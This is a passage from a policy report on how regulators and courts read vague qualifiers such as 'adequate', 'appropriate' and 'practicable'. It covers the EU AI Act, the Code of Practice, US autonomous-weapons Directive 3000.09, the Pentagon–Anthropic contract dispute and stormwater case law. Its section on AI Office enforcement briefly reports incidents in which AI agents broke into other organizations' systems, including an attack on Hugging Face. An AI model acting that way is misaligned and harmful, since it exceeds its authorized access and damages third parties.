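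Lawmakers defined one new qualifier in more detail than usual. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A system not built for this purpose is still illegal if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. Because of the word "demonstrably", a provider needs evidence that its safeguards work, though what counts as "sufficiently" is still open to argument.

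### Guidelines and standards that arrived late

The Commission missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on Article 6 and issued a draft on May 19, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The draft has 148 pages on the listed uses and six on general principles. The law firm Paul Weiss' summary of the July amendments, *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, still described the guidelines as a draft, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

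A provider might market a versatile system to employers but prohibit its use for hiring in the terms of service. Under the general principles in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that prohibition is not enough to avoid high-risk classification if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. Regulators would look at all the company's materials together. The guidelines would not be binding even in final form, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

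Harmonised standards will have more legal weight. These are technical specifications that private European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. A standard on accuracy, for example, could in practice settle what "appropriate" means for most companies.

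The Commission asked for AI standards in 2023, but the standards bodies missed its April 2025 deadline. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council still cited the standards' "delayed availability" as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Engineers and company representatives on technical committees are therefore doing much of the interpreting, years after the vote on the Act. Their interpretation won't be final, because the Court of Justice held in 2016, in a dispute over building materials, that it can interpret harmonised standards too.

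National regulators were also slow to prepare. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, cites a European Parliament briefing showing that only eight of the EU's 27 member states had notified the Commission of their central contact point for supervision by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. A company's own reading of "appropriate" is likely to stand for some time where no regulator is ready to question it.

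### What the Court of Justice made of "appropriate" security

No EU court appears to have ruled on any of these qualifiers, but the Court of Justice has interpreted very similar words in data protection law. In 2019 hackers stole the data of more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it online. One victim sued for compensation, arguing that the agency had failed in its duty to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures". A Bulgarian court rejected the claim, and the appeal court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the duty, which it answered in December 2023 in case C-340/21.

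The judges held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The law requires measures suited to the risk, not a guarantee against every break-in, which protects an organization from being judged purely in hindsight.

But the tax agency could not rely on its own opinion either. The Court accepted that an organization has some discretion in choosing its measures, but held that national judges must examine the substance of those measures, not just check that the organization followed a procedure. A judge has to identify the risks and then consider whether the measures' content and implementation suited those risks.

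The Court also put the burden of proof on the agency. People whose data has leaked rarely know how the organization protected it, so the duty would have little force if they had to prove the failure. An expert report can help, but judges can't treat one as always necessary or always sufficient. To escape liability for damage caused by criminals, the agency had to prove that it was in no way responsible.

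If courts applied the same approach to AI, the theft of a model's weights would not by itself show that the developer's cybersecurity was less than "adequate". The developer would have to produce its threat assessments, access controls and test results, and a judge would decide whether they matched the danger.

The Court may well apply much of this to the AI Act. It tends to read similar words in EU laws consistently unless their text or purpose supports a different reading, and both laws tie the strength of the measures to the risk. The AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to demonstrate, when an authority makes a reasoned request, that the system conforms.

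Unlike the AI Act, data protection law has an explicit principle of accountability, on which the Court based its ruling on the burden of proof. It also lists the cost of implementation among the factors that determine what is appropriate, while Article 15 of the AI Act does not mention cost. That could make the AI duty stricter. But a regulator that wants to fine a company will ordinarily have to prove the violation, even if the company has to supply the documents.

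The Bulgarian case also reached the Court because an individual could sue for compensation. The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator but gives them no equivalent right to damages, so fewer disputes about its qualifiers may get to a judge. But new EU product liability rules, which cover software put on the market after December 9, 2026, let a court presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, someone injured by a high-risk system could therefore ask a court to decide whether its accuracy was "appropriate".

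### How the Code of Practice defines "appropriate"

For the most capable general-purpose models, the Code of Practice already sets out what "appropriate" means. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter uses the word often and defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company can meet that test through best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative approach.

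None of the company frameworks discussed earlier limits the meaning of "appropriate" this way. Under the Code's definition, a measure that does too little to control the risk isn't appropriate, however convenient it is. The word "necessary" favors the company, since it suggests that a signatory need not do more than the purpose requires.

The Code's principle of proportionality has a similar effect. Scrutiny, and especially the level of detail in documents, should match the systemic risk, and signatories don't have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. But the Code also recognizes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. A company that argues for lighter treatment because the evidence of danger is weak would have to address that passage too.

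The clearest test of proportionality is the provision that lets a signatory skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must not raise any materially different risk scenario, and the signatory must not know of any difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

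The Code's condition for "similarly safe" status is tighter than the one Google applied to Deep Think in February 2026, although Google has signed the Code. Under the Code, a rise in benchmark score as large as Deep Think's would rule out that status if the benchmark was relevant to a systemic risk, so any dispute would be about whether it was relevant.

A signatory can also do without an outside evaluator if it can't find a qualified one. It must show that it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that consults experts only "as available and appropriate", the wording in OpenAI's framework written for the Code, doesn't have to do such work first.

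The Commission has begun to explain the Code's remaining open-ended terms. Commitment 8 requires companies to define who is responsible for systemic risk and to give those people "appropriate resources". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. It also applies proportionality, which limits the burden on companies, and *effet utile*, which requires a reading that gives the provision practical effect. These two principles of EU law can conflict. The report ends with a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities, which makes it harder for a company to claim that it misunderstood the duty.

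Companies can demonstrate compliance with the Act by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a company has complied. The European Parliament and Council note that codes have "limited legal effect" and, unlike harmonised standards, create no presumption of conformity. A company that refuses to sign must show in another way that it meets the same duties.

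### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict market access, and the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine under the Act would be about $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Even a 0.7 percent chance of a $600 million fine has an expected cost of $4.2 million, more than the $3.8 million that a launch delay cost such a company in the earlier example. Any actual fine must be proportionate and might be far smaller, but a company would find it harder to treat the penalty as a minor expense.

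Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24 and asked developers of the most capable models extra questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 recipients and covered safety and copyright.

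The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents over the summer in which their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the questions concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Act and the Code leave companies a good deal of judgment in these areas, so the answers could give the Office its first detailed view of how companies have exercised that judgment.

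On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also called the Act "fully enforced", which could be true only of the rules already in application, since the high-risk rules won't start until December 2027.

The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not cover the incidents at all, a defense that would not depend on how "adequate" or "appropriate" is read. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether it does. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission could answer that testing in real-world conditions falls outside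 that exclusion, or that the incidents revealed weaknesses in models already on sale.

As of early December 2026, the AI Office had not announced a fine, a recall or a finding that any developer had broken the rules on general-purpose models. If it fines a company, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the penalty. A challenge to a fine would probably give the Court its first chance to decide how much "adequate" requires of an AI developer.

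## "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in US weapons policy

The main qualifier in US policy on autonomous weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that has been in Directive 3000.09 since 2012. No outside body interprets it in the way that an EU court may one day decide how much "adequate" requires of AI developers. In 2026 the phrase also became relevant to a dispute over which military uses an AI company may refuse.

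### What the Directive requires

Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of the Directive, the design of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must let its commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment". Because this duty concerns design, a weapon can meet it if its controls and its crew's training leave room for judgment, even if a commander then judges badly. A separate sentence requires people who authorize or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

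An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A drone is semi-autonomous if the operator launches it at a tank column she has seen on a screen, but autonomous if she sends it to search a valley for any tank of a certain model, because a type of target doesn't count as a specific group.

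The Directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or "systems that are not weapon systems". The last exclusion matters for language models because software that analyzes intelligence and recommends targets can influence whom a missile hits without being a weapon itself. The Directive mentions cueing and prioritizing targets, but only as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system would require a new definition.

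Most autonomous weapons need two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. Three senior officials conduct each review. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second.

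Before development, the officials must verify that the design would let people exercise appropriate judgment when the military uses the weapon as planned. They also check that the weapon would finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request operator input. Before fielding, they need a completed legal review and a demonstration that the controls, training and doctrine allow that judgment. These criteria indirectly give "appropriate" some meaning, because a weapon that could leave its assigned area and keep attacking would fail even if the officials read the word loosely.

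Four groups of weapons don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment, such as incoming missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

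These weapons still have to meet the core requirement, but go through ordinary approval procedures. Department guidance is supposed to require programs to document why a weapon is exempt, much as the EU AI Act requires a provider to document why its system isn't high-risk. An approved weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, and deciding what counts as substantial requires judgment.

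Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to grant the waiver for "urgent military need". The waiver can remove the senior review and its criteria, but not the core sentence, the testing rules or the separate duty to conduct legal reviews. A program with a waiver must still build a weapon that allows appropriate levels of human judgment, but it no longer has to prove this to the senior officials. The Directive doesn't define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the Deputy Secretary to give reasons.

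### From the 2012 text to the 2023 text

The core sentence of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* hardly changed between the 2012 version and the current one, which replaced "shall" with "will", but the surrounding provisions changed more.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and training | Must "ensure" that weapons work as expected | Must provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
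| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Protect crewed bases and platforms | May also protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start choosing their own targets | No specific rule |
| Who may request a waiver | Three officials, joined by "and" | Any one of four officials |
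| Legal review | A waiver could not remove it | A waiver can remove it from the senior review, but a separate duty remains |

"Sufficient confidence" is a more realistic standard than "ensure", since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle, but someone must still decide how much confidence is enough. Under the current text, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

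The 2012 policy exempted a drone program from senior review only if the drone was designed not to pick new targets when jamming cut its link. Since 2023, a program loses the exemption only if its drone has a mode in which it is "intended" to act autonomously, so the program's own statement of intent matters more than it did.

Paul Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, called the 2023 revision the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. A Department of Defense official described it as a clarification. Breaking Defense reported that the document had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a working group to help programs through the process, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Comparing the two texts mostly supports that judgment, although the wider exemption and the altered waiver do more than clarify.

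### How officials read "appropriate"

The Directive's glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "fielding" but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch has criticized the omission, which American officials defend as deliberate. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that "appropriate" was a flexible term because the right level of judgment could vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the setting, and even between functions of the same weapon.

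The appropriate level of human judgment varies for a good practical reason. The crew of a ship under attack by twenty missiles may have only seconds to respond, so they can exercise more judgment by deciding in advance when the ship's guns may fire than by approving each shot. When a drone is looking for fighters in a town, civilians may be nearby, and an operator may have time to look again before it strikes.

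The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the official reading of "appropriate levels of human judgment". People must take part in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the Directive bans no autonomous weapons and doesn't require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who selects each target.

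So the phrase requires at least that someone decide to use the weapon, since otherwise no human judgment would be involved. It is unclear how much more it requires. Suppose one commander sends an autonomous drone to search 10 square kilometers for 20 minutes, and another sends one to search 1,000 square kilometers for a week. Both have assessed the surroundings and decided to deploy a weapon, but the second knows far less about who will be there when the drone fires.

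The Directive's limits on time and area depend on the commander's intentions, so they don't settle the matter. If the second commander intended a week-long search of the whole area, the drone would stay within those limits. The reviewing officials could still decide that a week was too long and refuse to approve such a weapon. But the text contains no figure that would require them to refuse, and an outsider couldn't show that they had misread it.

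### What the law of war could add

The legal scholar Dan Saxon has examined what "appropriate levels of human judgment" could mean under the law of war. The question arises because the Directive requires that people use these weapons lawfully and that legal reviews address the law of war in particular.

That law prohibits attacks on civilians, and attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Someone has to assess whether an attack would break either rule. A weapon that leaves its commander unable to do this can hardly allow an "appropriate" level of judgment, whatever the mission. The commander who launches the week-long search may have no sound basis for estimating how many civilians will enter the area, which would be a legal objection to that use as well as a policy one. But the law doesn't fix how long before a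 strike a person must make the assessment.

Attackers must also take "feasible precautions" to reduce harm to civilians. The best-known statement of this duty is in Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified that protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. It has also joined later agreements on mines and incendiary weapons, which define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

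A commander may therefore reject a precaution that is physically possible if it would endanger the mission or the troops too much. The agreement on mines is more specific than the general definition because it lists relevant circumstances, such as the long-term effect on civilians, whether fences and warning signs are possible, and whether alternatives to mines are available.

Judges assess such choices without hindsight. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had ordered his troops to devastate northern Norway as they retreated. He expected Soviet forces to pursue them, but they did not. The judges doubted that the destruction had been necessary. They convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on that charge because, given how the situation appeared to him, he could honestly have believed it was necessary.

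A later tribunal put more weight on what a commander should have known. In the 2003 *Galić* judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this test, as under the EU Court of Justice's ruling on data security, sincerity isn't a complete defense.

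If an operator can easily keep a video link to an autonomous drone and stop it when civilians appear, a commander who gave up the link for convenience would struggle to argue that keeping it wasn't feasible. If the enemy jams the link, keeping it may no longer be feasible, which would excuse its absence. The commander must still decide whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive without the link, and call off the attack if so, because an excessive attack is unlawful even when no further precaution is feasible.

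Judges have interpreted attackers' duties in trials over real attacks, with victims and evidence, though such trials are rare. No similar body of decisions interprets "appropriate levels of human judgment." Officials review a weapon's design inside the department, often years before anyone uses the weapon, and they don't publish their reasoning.

### What the public knows about reviews and waivers

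By 2022, ten years after the Pentagon issued the Directive, no part of the department had triggered the full senior review. Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, confirmed this at a symposium, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, but he considered the policy a success so far.

Several explanations would fit that record. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review. Program managers may also have kept a person in charge of selecting targets to avoid the review, which CSIS called "incredibly rigorous". In that case the review would have restrained the military without ever taking place. Or managers might have stretched an exemption, for example by saying they did not intend to use a weapon's autonomous mode. The public can't tell which explanation is right, because the department doesn't disclose its decisions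 that a weapon is exempt.

The public record since then is even thinner. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) said the department was always evaluating which reviews potential weapons needed, but could not comment on any particular one. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still unwilling to reveal much about how it applies the Directive. There appears to be no public list of weapons that have passed or failed review, or public record of a Deputy Secretary granting or refusing a waiver. This is only weak evidence that nobody has used the waiver, because the Directive never required the department to announce one.

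Congress is entitled to more information than the public. By law, the Secretary of Defense must send its defense committees a report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A newer provision, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the Secretary to notify the committees of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the rationale, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The requirement also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't avoid it by replacing the current one.

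This makes the waiver harder to use, because an official has to defend it in writing to people who control the department's budget. But the notice may arrive after the weapon is already in use, and its most informative parts may be in a classified annex. The 30-day notice requirement also covers only waivers, so it doesn't apply when a program concludes that its weapon is exempt. An official who wants to avoid attention therefore has a reason to read an exemption broadly rather than seek a formal waiver.

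### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered an update of the Directive within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, which would leave the 2023 text in force.

The memorandum doesn't specify what should happen to "appropriate levels of human judgment". It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, but also for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An official could cite the first passage to keep the senior review and the second to shorten it. CSIS notes that the Directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could keep it current, but they would also give the department a yearly chance to relax a requirement it found inconvenient.

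In a letter of June 12, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried rewrite of the Directive could reduce testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He added that enemies might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to provoke such incidents, hoping that allies would then restrict American access to their territory. He asked how the new version would guard against this, and also asked about software that recommends targets. An earlier law requires the Secretary to tell Congress about any change to the Directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. Like California's rule on safety frameworks, this law requires changes to be justified, but Congress would need to pass another law to stop one.

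The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, finished on June 10, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and list what it involves. Weapons would have to allow supervision by operators and include ways to intervene or end an engagement, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how they selected their targets.

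The list would give an interpreter much more guidance than the bare phrase. It might also prohibit some weapons that the Directive permits. The Directive allows a weapon, once approved, to select and attack targets without further intervention, while the draft seems to require that someone always be able to supervise and stop it. A weapon designed to keep seeking targets after it loses contact with its operator would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. Pentagon lawyers might answer that supervision need not be continuous.

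The Arms Control Association also notes that the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would have the department's independent testing office check whether weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A more precise duty will have less effect if the office lacks the staff to check it.

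### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon was free to interpret its own phrase, but one of its suppliers, Anthropic, tried to set a firmer limit by contract. In July 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic said that Claude was reportedly the frontier model the department used most, for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited customers from using Claude to design weapons or incite violence.

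According to the Congressional Research Service, the dispute grew after reports that the military had used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. When Anthropic reportedly asked how the department was using its model, officials became concerned that the company might try to restrict some operations. The department wanted AI companies to permit use for "all lawful purposes", and in January it adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use", the Arms Control Association reported.

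Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policy but would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to autonomous weapons because current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He did not object to them in principle and said they might "prove critical for our national defense".

The limit on weapons was stricter than the Directive, which allows fully autonomous weapons after a senior review. The limit may have had little immediate effect, because the department is not publicly known to have put Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The disagreement was largely about who would decide in future. The Pentagon could reasonably worry about a supplier interpreting its own contract during an operation, and could argue that elected leaders and the officers under them should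 make military decisions. Anthropic could reply that it knew its model's weaknesses better than the customer did, and that it had no duty to sell the model for a purpose it considered unsafe.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defense contractors from working with it. The department allowed up to six months to switch to other products.

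Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts on March 9. A federal district court in California granted the company a preliminary injunction on March 26, and the federal appeals court in Washington refused its request for a stay on April 8. The refusal did not formally reverse the California order, because the two orders came from separate filings, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that it undid the injunction. Both orders covered only what should happen while the cases continued. Anthropic was challenging what it saw as government retaliation, so even a final judgment would not necessarily clarify how much human judgment a weapon requires.

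The June memorandum made the government's position general policy. The White House ordered agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on, disable it, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Breaking Defense read this as aimed at any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI.

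The text may be narrower than that. A technical switch that turns a model off clearly gives a company the ability to prevent its use. A Pentagon promise not to put the model in an autonomous weapon provides no such switch, though the company might be able to prevent some uses if it could enforce the promise in court. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* distinguishes who controls a deployed system from what the system may lawfully do, and finds that the clause settles the first question.

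The government also gave itself an escape clause. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for disfavored suppliers whose services are necessary to national security, and must report each one in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense noted that this would cover Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model in use at the National Security Agency. The Directive's waiver for autonomous weapons has no such time limit.

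### Contract limits that depend on the customer's own rules

A company can accept "any lawful use" and still appear to restrict autonomous weapons if its contract refers to existing law and policy. OpenAI took this approach in its agreement with the Pentagon, parts of which it published in February 2026. The agreement allows the Department to use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, but bars it from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control.

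The clause adds little unless some rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". On the official reading, a commander can exercise that judgment by deciding to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets. If "human control" in the contract means that a person must approve each target, the Directive never requires it for an approved autonomous weapon, so the clause would not apply. If it means the same as the Directive's phrase, the clause applies but prohibits only what the Pentagon already considers inappropriate.

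The effect also depends on whether the contract refers to the rules as they stood on a fixed date or as they change. OpenAI has said that its agreement ties the Pentagon to the policies in force when the two sides signed it. That would be a valuable protection, since the White House ordered a rewrite of the Directive about three months later. But "where Department policy requires" could also refer to the policy at the time of use, in which case the Pentagon could change what the contract requires by changing its policy.

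| Limit in the contract | If the Pentagon weakens the Directive | If Congress makes the Directive's requirements law |
|---|---|---|
| No fully autonomous weapons | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Any lawful use | Probably stays the same | Becomes stricter |
| What Department policy requires at the time of use | Becomes weaker | Becomes stricter if the Pentagon updates its policy to match |
| What Department policy required on a fixed date | Stays the same | Stays the same, but the new law also binds the Pentagon |

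The second row depends on what "lawful" includes. The Directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon might break it without breaking a statute or the law of war. In that case, a contract for "any lawful use" would not make the Directive's requirements binding between the parties. The Senate committee's proposal would change this by writing the requirement of human judgment into law. Every "any lawful use" contract would then become stricter without being renegotiated.

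Even a contract that specifies the 2023 version of the Directive adopts its exemptions and its waiver if it adopts the whole document. If the Deputy Secretary waived the senior review for a weapon that used a company's model, the Pentagon could argue that it had followed the 2023 policy exactly. To prevent this, a company would have to copy the duties it cared about into the contract and leave out the waiver. It could at least require the department to notify it of any waiver.

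The company would also need to know how the military was using its model. Much of that work is classified, and Anthropic's dispute reportedly began when it asked about such use. Under the June memorandum, a company that discovered a breach could not keep the ability to switch the system off. It could complain, go to court or decline to renew the contract, but officials might treat this as part of a pattern and end the relationship first. Anthropic's flat ban was much clearer than a clause that borrows the Pentagon's own policy, but the Pentagon would not sign it.

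## How courts have read "practicable" and "feasible"

No court has decided what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires, but judges have for decades interpreted similar words, such as "practicable" and "feasible", in laws on stormwater pollution and workplace safety. Their decisions are a test of the third view, that a vague phrase gains real meaning when an outsider applies it. The results have varied widely, and much depended on which side had to prove what.

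### Storm sewers and the "maximum extent practicable"

Rain carries oil, metals, trash and sewage from city streets into storm drains, which usually empty into rivers or the sea without treatment. In 1987 the US Congress amended the Clean Water Act to require permits for many of these systems. Each permit must include controls that reduce pollution "to the maximum extent practicable", but Congress did not define the phrase. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), or a state agency it has authorized, issues the permits.

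In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Browner* (1999), two environmental groups challenged EPA's permits for five local governments in Arizona, including Phoenix and Tucson. They argued that the permits did not ensure compliance with the state's water quality standards, which set how clean a river or lake must be. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, held that Congress had required industrial sites to meet those standards strictly but had given cities the "practicable" duty instead. A city could therefore comply with its permit even if the river still failed to meet the standards.

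However, the judges also held that EPA could demand more of cities if it chose to. The same sentence of the Act lets the regulator add any other provisions it "determines appropriate" for controlling the pollutants. The word "appropriate" gave the regulator more power here because the regulator decided what was appropriate, whereas in company frameworks it usually reduces what a developer must do. A California appeals court later upheld a permit that builders had challenged on the ground that regulators could never ask for more than the practicable maximum.

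### Programs that cities wrote for themselves

In 1999 EPA extended the permit system to smaller storm sewers, mostly those serving fewer than 100,000 people. A city could join a general permit, which covers many dischargers at once, by filing a notice that described its own pollution program. The program had to address six subjects, including educating the public and controlling runoff from building sites. Under EPA's rule, a city that carried out its program had by definition reduced pollution to the maximum extent practicable, even if no official had reviewed the program first.

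The Ninth Circuit's *Environmental Defense Center, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2003) rejected this arrangement. The majority wrote that nothing stopped a city from "misunderstanding or misrepresenting its own stormwater situation" and proposing measures that achieved far less than the practicable maximum, and that nobody would check whether its decision was "reasonable, or even good faith". EPA replied that regulators and citizens could still bring enforcement actions. But the Act requires the permit itself to demand practicable reductions, and the judges held that a permit based on an unread notice did not meet that requirement.

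The court did not object to cities designing their own programs, and called the involvement of regulated parties "laudable". But it said a regulator had to give every program "meaningful review", and the public had to be able to see the notices and request a hearing. EPA had argued that freedom-of-information laws already made the notices available. The court found this too uncertain, since access would depend on each state's and locality's laws.

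In support, the Ninth Circuit cited its own 1992 decision against a scheme that let industrial sites self-report whether they needed a permit. Google's treatment of Deep Think is closer to that earlier scheme, because the company itself decided whether its duty to reassess the model applied.

### Review without a definition

EPA took 13 years to comply fully, and acted only after environmental groups went back to court to force it. Its December 2016 rule gave regulators two options (EPA, 2016). They can put every requirement into one general permit, or issue a basic permit and add requirements for each city after reading its notice and hearing public comments. With either option, the regulator decides what is practicable.

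The rule also requires permit terms to be "clear, specific, and measurable". In its proposal that January, EPA (2016) had given examples of wording too vague to qualify, such as undefined uses of "if feasible" and "as appropriate". Regulators were therefore supposed to keep permits free of the kind of qualifier that Congress had put in the statute.

For example, if a permit requires a city to inspect every large building site once a month, the city can't later argue that inspecting half of them was all that was practicable, because the regulator already considered what was practicable when it wrote the permit. NACWA (2016), an association of public clean-water utilities, anticipated this and complained that the requirement for measurable terms came "dangerously close to redefining" the statutory standard.

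Environmental groups had the opposite complaint. NRDC (2016) objected that EPA still had not set a national standard for what was practicable, so protection would differ from state to state. EPA had declined to define the phrase in 1999 so that cities could adapt their programs to local conditions. The 2016 rule added no new substantive requirements, which partly explains why EPA expected it to cost regulators only about $558,000 to $605,000 a year.

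In a Texas case that the Ninth Circuit described, EPA offered Abilene and Irving permits with numerical limits on the pollution leaving their pipes. The cities declined and kept negotiating over management programs. Their choice fits the critics' view that a party prefers a duty it can argue about, though the cities may have had good reason, since rainfall is hard to control and a single storm could put a city over a limit.

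### The Supreme Court's objection to end results

Many permits also contained a firmer term prohibiting discharges that contributed to a violation of water quality standards in the river or sea. San Francisco challenged such terms in EPA's permit for one of its treatment plants, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the city. According to SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the Court held that EPA cannot make a permit holder responsible for the quality of the water it discharges into. The majority called these terms "end-result" requirements and said EPA must work out what a discharger has to do.

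In a dissent quoted in Ballotpedia's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett called the majority's reading "wrong as a matter of ordinary English", because a limitation can name a result and leave the recipient to decide how to achieve it. As Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Misses the Reality of EPA Clean Water Act Permits* explains, the Court rejected San Francisco's broader argument that every permit condition expressed in words instead of numbers was invalid, so a regulator can still order a city to follow particular practices.

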